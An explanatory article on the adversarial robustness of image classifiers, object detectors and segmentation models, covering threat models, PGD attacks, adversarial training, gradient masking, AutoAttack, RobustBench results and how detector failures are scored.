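# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers, and why detection and segmentation models lag behind

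## Attacks on classifiers, detectors and segmentation models

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its output correct when someone deliberately alters the input, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label, such as "dog". Over about a decade, researchers have learned to train classifiers that withstand such changes to a measurable degree. They have had less success with object detectors, which put labelled boxes around the things in a picture, and with segmentation models, which label every pixel. Making any of these models more robust takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but classifiers gain more robustness than detectors for the same computing time and loss of accuracy.

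One possible reason detection and segmentation models lag behind is that researchers have paid less attention to their robustness. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, write that robustness has been studied less in detection than in classification, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) says the same of segmentation. But Lébé and colleagues also describe detection as the harder task, since the model has to locate objects as well as name them and the number of answers varies from image to image. For segmentation, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TsallisPGD* that an attacker has to flip thousands of pixel labels at once to ruin the output. Whether this difficulty helps the defender depends on how researchers train robust models.

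### What each model outputs

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Each image gets one label, which is either right or wrong, and an attacker needs to change only that label.

A detector returns a list. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, write it as

$$f(x) \to \{p_k, b_k\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

where $x$ is the image, $b_k$ gives the position, width and height of box number $k$, and $p_k$ holds a probability for each class, with "background" as one of the classes. The length of the list, $K$, varies with the image. This leaves many ways to go wrong. In their taxonomy of attacks, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, distinguish attackers who make real objects vanish from the list from those who fabricate objects or attach wrong labels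 to real ones. Some attackers only want to slow the detector down, which they do by flooding it with false boxes.

A segmentation model returns a map with one class for each pixel. The map has a fixed size, but it is large. Images in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of road scenes, measure 2048 by 1024 pixels, so a full-resolution map holds about two million labels. Lists of boxes and pixel maps are both structured outputs, meaning they have many linked parts.

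Most detectors and segmentation models contain most of a classifier. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) describes the usual design, in which a backbone network extracts features from the image. Developers first train the backbone as a classifier on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then add the parts specific to detection and train the whole model on images with labelled boxes. The detection head turns the features into predictions, typically with one branch for class scores and another for box coordinates. Some detectors, such as the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), do this in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate regions and then classifies and refines them. In a segmentation model, the head instead produces class scores for every pixel. Zhang and Wang point out that the class and box branches share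 the backbone, so a weakness there affects both.

A detector's raw output usually contains many near-copies of the same box. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them by keeping the box with the highest score, deleting other boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the highest-scoring box that remains. NMS has no learned parameters, and developers leave it out during training. Newer detectors such as DETR predict the whole set of boxes directly and do not use NMS.

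To score any of this, researchers need a measure of how well two regions agree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted region and the true region share, divided by the area that they cover together, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. For detectors the common score is AP50. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box. Average precision then summarises, over all confidence thresholds, how many of the reported boxes are correct and how many of the true objects the detector finds, and AP50 is the mean of this over the classes. (Many papers write mAP or mAP@50 for the same number.)

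For segmentation, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, give the IoU of a class $s$ as

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

where $TP_s$ counts the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP_s$ those it assigns wrongly, and $FN_s$ those it misses. The mean over classes is mIoU. Pixel accuracy, the plain share of pixels with the right label, usually comes out higher, because large easy regions such as road and sky dominate it. Both AP50 and mIoU have faults that matter under attack, and neither is comparable with the accuracy of a classifier point for point.

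### What the attacker may change and know

An adversarial example is an input that the model originally handled correctly but gets wrong after an attacker alters it slightly. Measuring robustness requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model defines it by stating what the attacker may change in the input, and also states what the attacker knows.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the first half as a set of allowed perturbations. Write $\delta$ for the change to the image, one number for each colour value of each pixel. The two usual ways to measure its size are

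$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the whole change, so a limit on it allows larger changes in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly the same. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 means that each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Some papers write this as ε = 8.

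Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and moving every one of them by 8/255, as an ℓ∞ budget of that size allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Lébé and colleagues illustrate their detector at an ℓ2 budget of 2. A claim of robustness "at ε = 2" is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the scale. Neither norm covers an attacker who can change one small region without limit, so attacks such as printed patches need a separate threat model.

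A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each input value. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the training data and training procedure. A black-box attacker has none of this information and has to query the model or build the attack on a substitute model, in which case it may not work on the target. Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks because security that depends on the attacker's ignorance may not last.

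### The attack and the training that answers it

Within a threat model, attacking is an optimisation problem. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

with the further condition that $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

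$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign, and moves each colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. Take a colour value of 100, a budget of 8 steps and α equal to 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection holds it there. (Despite the word "descent", the attacker is climbing the loss.)

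PGD can miss changes to an image that would make a model fail, so the model's true robustness may be lower than its score against PGD. For this reason, researchers working on classifiers settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of stronger attacks.

The same formulas serve all three tasks, and only the loss differs. For a classifier it is normally one cross-entropy term, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a segmentation model the attacker sums this term over all pixels. For a detector Li and colleagues add two parts,

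$$L_{\text{det}} = L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{box}}$$

where the first sums a penalty for wrong labels over all the objects in the image, and the second does the same for misplaced boxes. The attacker can raise either part alone or both together. Zhang and Wang found that an attack on one part also harms the other, but that the two gradients do not fully agree in direction. The perturbation is still a single $\delta$, and it has to serve every term in the sum. In a segmentation attack, by the count of Croce and colleagues, that means at least 100,000 pixels.

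The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images generated afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack described earlier. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights so that the average loss is low even on attacked images. Lébé and colleagues formulate the same problem for detectors, using a detection loss. Zhang and Wang observe that their version for detectors reduces to the classifier's if each image has a single label and a single box around the whole picture.

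The difficulty of attacking a model also makes it harder to defend, because adversarial training runs the attack at every update. Each attack step requires another gradient computation, so five steps make training take roughly six times as much computation. A model trained against a weak attack may also remain vulnerable to a stronger one. Croce and colleagues think this likely explains why adversarial training is so much harder for segmentation than for classification. They needed up to five attack steps and more passes through the data than in normal training to get satisfactory results.

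### Early attacks, late defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for deep image classifiers. They reversed the formula above by fixing the wrong label they wanted and searching for the smallest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that produced it. This attack made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a series of quite different pictures "ostrich". In an experiment on handwritten digits, a classifier was still 51% accurate under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while deliberately chosen changes with less than a tenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

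Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to small changes because they behave too much like linear models. If a linear model computes a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker can shift the sum by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε, but its effect grows with the number of values. Their fast gradient sign method is in effect PGD with one step of size ε. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it fooled one network on 89.4% of images, and training on such images reduced this to 17.9%. Classifiers therefore had a partial defence within a year of the first attack, though later work found that training on one-step attacks gave no protection against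 attacks with many steps.

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended attacks to structured outputs by treating each pixel or candidate box as a separate target. The method assigns a wrong label to every target and, at each step, alters the image to change the model's predictions only for targets it still classifies correctly. This cut the mIoU of one segmentation model from 65.5% to 4.1% and the mAP of a Faster R-CNN detector from 69.1% to 5.9%. Randomly shuffling the same perturbations lowered each score by less than half a point.

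Detection was harder to attack than segmentation. An image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes, and once the image changes, the detector may propose new boxes and classify those correctly. The attack got around this by loosening non-maximum suppression (NMS) while it ran, which gave it about 3,000 candidate boxes to target instead of 300.

Later the same year, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight segmentation architectures and found errors in all of them at a budget of a quarter of one brightness step. They also warned that findings about classifiers do not always carry over to segmentation models. In their tests, a 1.5-megabyte network was about as vulnerable as a 513-megabyte one, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found small networks to be the most fragile.

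Defences for detectors and segmentation models took longer to develop. In 2019, Zhang and Wang still called their work an initial attempt at making detectors robust. Li and colleagues found that attacks with a budget of 8/255 cut a standard Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 80.4 to 0.1, and they judged that earlier papers had overstated the robustness of their defended detectors. In 2023, six years after the first attacks on segmentation models, Croce and colleagues reported that they knew of no publicly available segmentation model that was robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

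## How image classifiers became more robust

By 2023, researchers working on classifiers were well ahead of those working on detection and segmentation. Anyone could download a classifier that labelled 93.27% of ordinary test images correctly and 71.07% correctly under attack. This required an effective training method, which dates from 2017, and a reliable test of robustness. The test that most researchers now use dates from 2020. Between 2017 and 2020, they often could not tell a robust model from one that merely defeated the attacks its developers had tried.

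Most of this work used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes compute-intensive training practical. The usual perturbation limit is ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. Researchers report each model's clean accuracy, measured on unattacked images, and its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

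### Training against many-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues partly relied on experiments to justify using PGD as a stand-in for the worst possible perturbation. When they started PGD from many random points around the same image, it ended at different points with similar losses. They reasoned that an attacker who relies on gradients is therefore unlikely to find anything much worse. Since researchers solve nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning with gradients, a network that resists PGD should resist most attacks that anyone can currently mount. The argument is not a proof, and attackers who use gradients more cleverly than plain PGD does might still succeed.

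PGD training held up reasonably well at first. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) describes it as the most successful defence of its time, with 44.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after several groups had attacked it. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, robust accuracy was 88.79% at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training against one-step attacks takes far less computation, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to many-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on one-step attacks at 12/255 had a robust accuracy of exactly zero but kept a clean accuracy of 80.23%, so the failure can't be detected from clean accuracy alone.

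*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast training method that still collapses in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% with a small network. Only training with many-step attacks did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

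Because PGD training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, many researchers looked for other defences. Many of the defences they found worked by gradient masking, which leaves a model vulnerable but stops its gradients from helping an attacker find the perturbations that break it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains the difference with a picture of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. A robust model's boundary is further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary where it was and changes only the gradient's direction, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves in the wrong direction.

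Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that gradient masking was common. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the kinds of useless gradient that Athalye and colleagues identified, each of which needed a different countermeasure.

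Some defences shatter the gradient by rounding the colour values or compressing the image before classifying it. These operations have no useful derivative, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the real operation forwards, then computed the gradient as if the operation had returned its input unchanged. This works because a compressed image still looks much like the original. Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so that the gradient differs every time. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences passes the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. To attack these, they rewrote the problem in terms of a different variable, for which the gradient stayed a usable size. Adversarial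 training with PGD was among the few defences that did not depend on masking the gradient.

This work gave researchers some ways to check whether an attack is working properly. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. With an unlimited budget, any attack should reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on voting papers, ran this last check. One standard attack with a budget of 255/255, which allows any image, still left a small network with 16% accuracy, so the attack must have failed.

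Masking can also arise by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in classifiers with a small extra network in front, even though every operation in them was differentiable. New defences also still fail old tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing checks would have exposed that defence. One is to plot the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes that trap an attack, and it became much smoother when the researchers switched off the model's random preprocessing.

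### AutoAttack

Breaking defences one at a time takes an expert a long time. Authors who test their own defence must choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss for the attack, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes these choices. They called it "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent" (quoted in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack became popular because its settings are fixed, it checks automatically whether an attack has converged, and it combines different kinds of attack.

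The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and checks whether the loss is still rising. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point found so far, so nobody has to tune the step size by hand.

The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defender can exploit, perhaps unintentionally: if the model is extremely confident, the probability of the correct label is almost exactly 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all class scores by 100 would have this effect without changing a single prediction. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids it. Write $z_i$ for the raw score of class $i$, $y$ for the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ for the highest and third-highest scores. In its basic form the loss is

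$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the attacker tries to make it negative. The denominator cancels the scale of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change the ratio. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that tries particular wrong classes one at a time.

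The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the label and then checks whether that change fits the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and is included mainly to catch masked gradients. It alters randomly chosen squares in the image and keeps each alteration that brings the model closer to an error.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On a sound model the later attacks usually find few further errors, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that FAB and Square Attack found none that the Auto-PGD attacks had missed. How far plain PGD overstates robustness depends on the model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that 40-step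 PGD overstated it by about one percentage point for the strong networks they trained. For a network trained on one-step attacks, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Ranking defences by their PGD scores would therefore favour one-step training, which is the weaker kind.

### RobustBench and the record by year

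*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) keeps a public leaderboard that applies a common test to models from different research groups. It counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and notes that it is often still unclear which approaches work.

RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions. The gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general, the model must give the same output each time it sees the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop when it classifies. Defences that violate these rules often only hinder gradient-based attacks, without making the model much more robust. RobustBench makes an exception for methods with a provable guarantee, such as randomized smoothing. As a result, the leaderboard provides little information about defences that rely on randomness or clean up the image first, some of which may work.

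The organisers want to show the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so besides using AutoAttack, they let anyone submit an attack designed for a particular model. They also offer many of the models for download. A user can load one with a single line of code, so researchers who need a robust backbone for a detector can start from one of these. The collection holds 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models on the full leaderboard, across four benchmarks.

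The following table gives the best CIFAR-10 result from each year at ℓ∞ 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | – | 44.71 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
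| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra photographs, stronger data augmentation | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2022 | WideResNet-A4, a redesigned architecture | 91.58 | 65.79 |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16, generated images | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, more generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer, generated images | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The rows from 2019 to 2024 come from RobustBench, where an ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The 2018 figure predates AutoAttack and would probably be lower under it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports the 2025 figure for its own model, using AutoAttack. That model is not on the RobustBench list.

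Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10.

*MeanSparse* (2024) is the one rival for that place. It adds a step to adversarially trained networks that blocks small variations of a feature around its average before each activation function. Bunzel, who uses AutoAttack scores, gives 75.28% for the best such network on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. The RobustBench tables give 73.10% and 58.92%, probably because the organisers want the lowest known accuracy and used a stronger attack aimed at this method. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the lower figure is slightly below that of the best network with the same architecture but without the step. If the lower figures are right, the step added no robustness, and AutoAttack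 overstated the networks' robustness by two or three points. That error is small compared with the ones Athalye and colleagues found, but it is as large as some of the yearly gains in the table.

On ImageNet, the top RobustBench entry is a Swin-L, a type of transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. RobustBench is a good guide to which methods hold up, but its list leaves out larger models that score much higher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points by training very large transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion images from the web. Their best model, available from their public repository, has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy. They reduced the computation needed by training it mostly on images of 84 by 84 pixels and using attacks of two or three steps.

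### What raised the scores

The leaderboard contains several pairs of models that differ mainly in one ingredient.

| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 | 65.87 |
| Generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14 | 66.10 |
| Images from a better diffusion model | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10 | 70.69 |
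| Larger network | ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | 58.50 | 66.10 |
| Weight averaging | WideResNet-34-R | 61.56 | 62.54 |
| Redesigned architecture | WideResNet-70-16 to RaWideResNet-70-16 | 70.69 | 71.07 |

In the comparisons of extra photographs, network size and weight averaging, both models come from the same paper. The other comparisons use models from different papers, so part of the difference may come from longer training or other details.

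More data improved robustness the most. Networks overfit badly when adversarial training repeats the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers first added photographs from outside the dataset. From 2021 they turned to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These models had been trained on the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so they required no new ones, yet their images improved robustness about as much as additional real photographs did.

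Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture with a vision transformer. With real photographs alone, it had 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When one image in ten was a generated one, this rose to 62.63%, and it peaked at 73.77% with nine in ten. Generated images alone gave 73.56%. Clean accuracy rose as well, from 77.16% to over 94%, so in this case robustness did not come at the expense of ordinary accuracy. (Transformers need more data than other networks, and a WideResNet would probably gain less.)

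Larger networks also help, and they improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Between the two networks in the table, clean accuracy rose by less than 1.5 points while robust accuracy rose by 7.6. Wu and colleagues found that longer training could help as much as a larger network. Their smaller transformer went from 71.31% to 72.52% when they trained it three times as long, while a larger one trained for the original time reached 72.17%. The record of 74.97% came from combining a larger network with longer training.

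Many of these recipes use the TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. They derived it from a decomposition of the robust error, but as a recipe it is simple:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much an attack on the image changes the predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight β sets how much stability matters relative to correctness. In theory, raising β increases robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, their transformer's clean accuracy did fall, by 2.1 points, but its robust accuracy peaked at β = 3 and then fell slightly.

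TRADES itself explains little of the progress since 2019. Its original entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 53.08%. A 2020 entry by Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with a somewhat larger network. It used the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues but stopped training before the network overfitted.

Weight averaging adds almost no computation to training. The weights fluctuate from one update to the next, so researchers keep a running average of them and use that average as the final model. In the matched pair, this improved the result by about one point.

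Changing the architecture added only 0.4 points in the WideResNet pair. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that small architectural changes had a large effect on ImageNet, above all replacing a modern network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few ordinary convolutions. A small network with this design has 49.46% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 34.96% for an older ResNet-50, though the training recipes also differ.

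### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how much further the same ingredients could take CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, one of which has the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

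where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with an infinite network and infinite data, and in their version both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the images are.

The fitted formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and its robust accuracy was 71.59%, about a point above the previous record. With more computing, they reached 73.71%.

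In the longer run, however, they expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic images. They estimate that coming close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their largest run took a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast deserves some suspicion because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and is fitted to only one family of networks. The later record by Wu and colleagues came from a transformer, but it is only 1.3 points higher.

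They also looked at why the curve levels off. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would get all the other images right, the three would average 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged that the original label no longer fitted 727 of the images, because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made the image look convincingly like another class. Without those images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The evidence is thin, since there were only three human raters, all from the same team, and the attacks had targeted the network, not people. But it does suggest that at 8/255 on such tiny pictures, some of the remaining error comes from images whose labels are no longer valid.

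### Costs and blind spots

Even the best robust classifiers lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained with ten-step PGD had 46.95% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

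Papers rarely show how much clean accuracy robust models lose, since they tend to compare robust models with each other. Bunzel compared each model on RobustBench with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or a related one for about half of the models. Among models evaluated against ℓ∞ attacks, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points. The ordinary models' scores come from papers with different training recipes, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

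The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 77.35% for those from 2024. Some researchers reduce the loss further by combining two classifiers. One 2024 entry on RobustBench mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one, and has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training still takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training update take nine times as much compute as a normal one, and larger networks and datasets add to that. Wu and colleagues trained their largest transformer for 10,000 epochs on images 32 pixels wide, using part of a Google supercomputer. At the speed they report, this would take about 43 hours if an epoch means 50,000 images.

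The protection mostly covers the kind of change used in training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cited several studies that found this. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and reported an average gap of 23.5 points between their usual score and the worst case. This preprint misquotes at least one RobustBench score, so its figure is only a rough guide. The architecture can reduce the problem. On ImageNet, the convolutional first layer improved robustness to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks more than to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

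Adversarial training has mixed effects on robustness to ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and fog. Croce and colleagues tested four of their CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones managed between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over many types of disturbance, adversarial training tends to help on CIFAR-10, where one ℓ∞-trained network scores 82.82% and the ordinary one 73.46%. On the equivalent ImageNet test, an adversarially trained WideResNet scores 36.09%, slightly below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

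## What counts as a failure when the output is boxes or a pixel map

Robust accuracy is simple to define for a classifier because every answer is either right or wrong. A list of boxes or a pixel map can be partly right, and two outputs with the same number of errors can have very different consequences. Researchers therefore have to decide which errors count and how much, and their choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

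### Missing, false, mislabelled and displaced boxes

For each candidate box, a detector predicts whether there is an object, where it is and what class it belongs to. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, treated these predictions as separate targets and built one attack that makes all objects vanish, another that fabricates false ones and a third that mislabels real ones. The mislabelling attack keeps the boxes in place and changes only the classes, as in one example where the detector labelled a stop sign as an umbrella.

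Vanishing and fabrication are closely related. Many detectors give each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) bases both attacks on a loss that measures how far these scores are from those expected for an empty scene. An attacker can lower this loss step by step to make objects vanish from the detector's output, or raise it to fill the output with false ones.

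The usual score for detectors, mAP, hardly distinguishes these outcomes. With ten attack steps and a budget of about 8/255, Chow and colleagues reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC, a 20-class photo dataset, from 83.43% to 0.31% with a vanishing attack and to 1.41% with a fabrication attack. Mislabelling each object as the class the detector scored as least likely reduced it to 1.73%. All three scores are close to zero, but the detector's output is an empty list in the first case, a list full of false alarms in the second and a list of well-placed boxes with the wrong labels in the third. A car that uses the detector to brake for pedestrians would drive on after a vanishing attack and keep stopping after a fabrication attack.

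To separate the failures, Chow and colleagues also define a success rate for each attack. For vanishing, it is the share of boxes reported on clean images that no box in the attacked output overlaps by at least a set IoU. For fabrication, it is the share of images on which the number of boxes goes up. For mislabelling, it is the share of the original boxes that still have a matching box, now with the attacker's chosen class. But if an attack removes two real boxes and adds two false ones, the number of boxes stays the same, so the image does not count towards the fabrication rate. All three rates also compare the attacked output with the detector's own clean output, so an object that the detector missed on the clean image never counts.

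An attacker can displace boxes by raising the loss for box coordinates, although none of the three attacks aims to do this. *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detector errors, classifies a displaced box as a localisation error. According to Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, a box has this error if its class is right but its IoU with the true box is at least 0.10 and below 0.50. Below 0.10, the toolbox treats the box as a false alarm on the background.

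How far a box can move before it fails depends on its size. If a box of width $w$ slides sideways by $s$ pixels, its IoU with the original is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

AP50 gives every object of a class the same weight, but it tolerates much less movement, in pixels, for small objects than for large ones. If a predicted box that matches its object exactly is shifted 7 pixels horizontally, its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true box falls to 13/27, or about 0.48, for a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and to 193/207, or about 0.93, for a box of 200 by 200 pixels. The small box no longer counts as correct, because AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5. A box reaches that limit when it has moved by a third of its width, which is just under 7 pixels for the small box and almost 67 for the large one.

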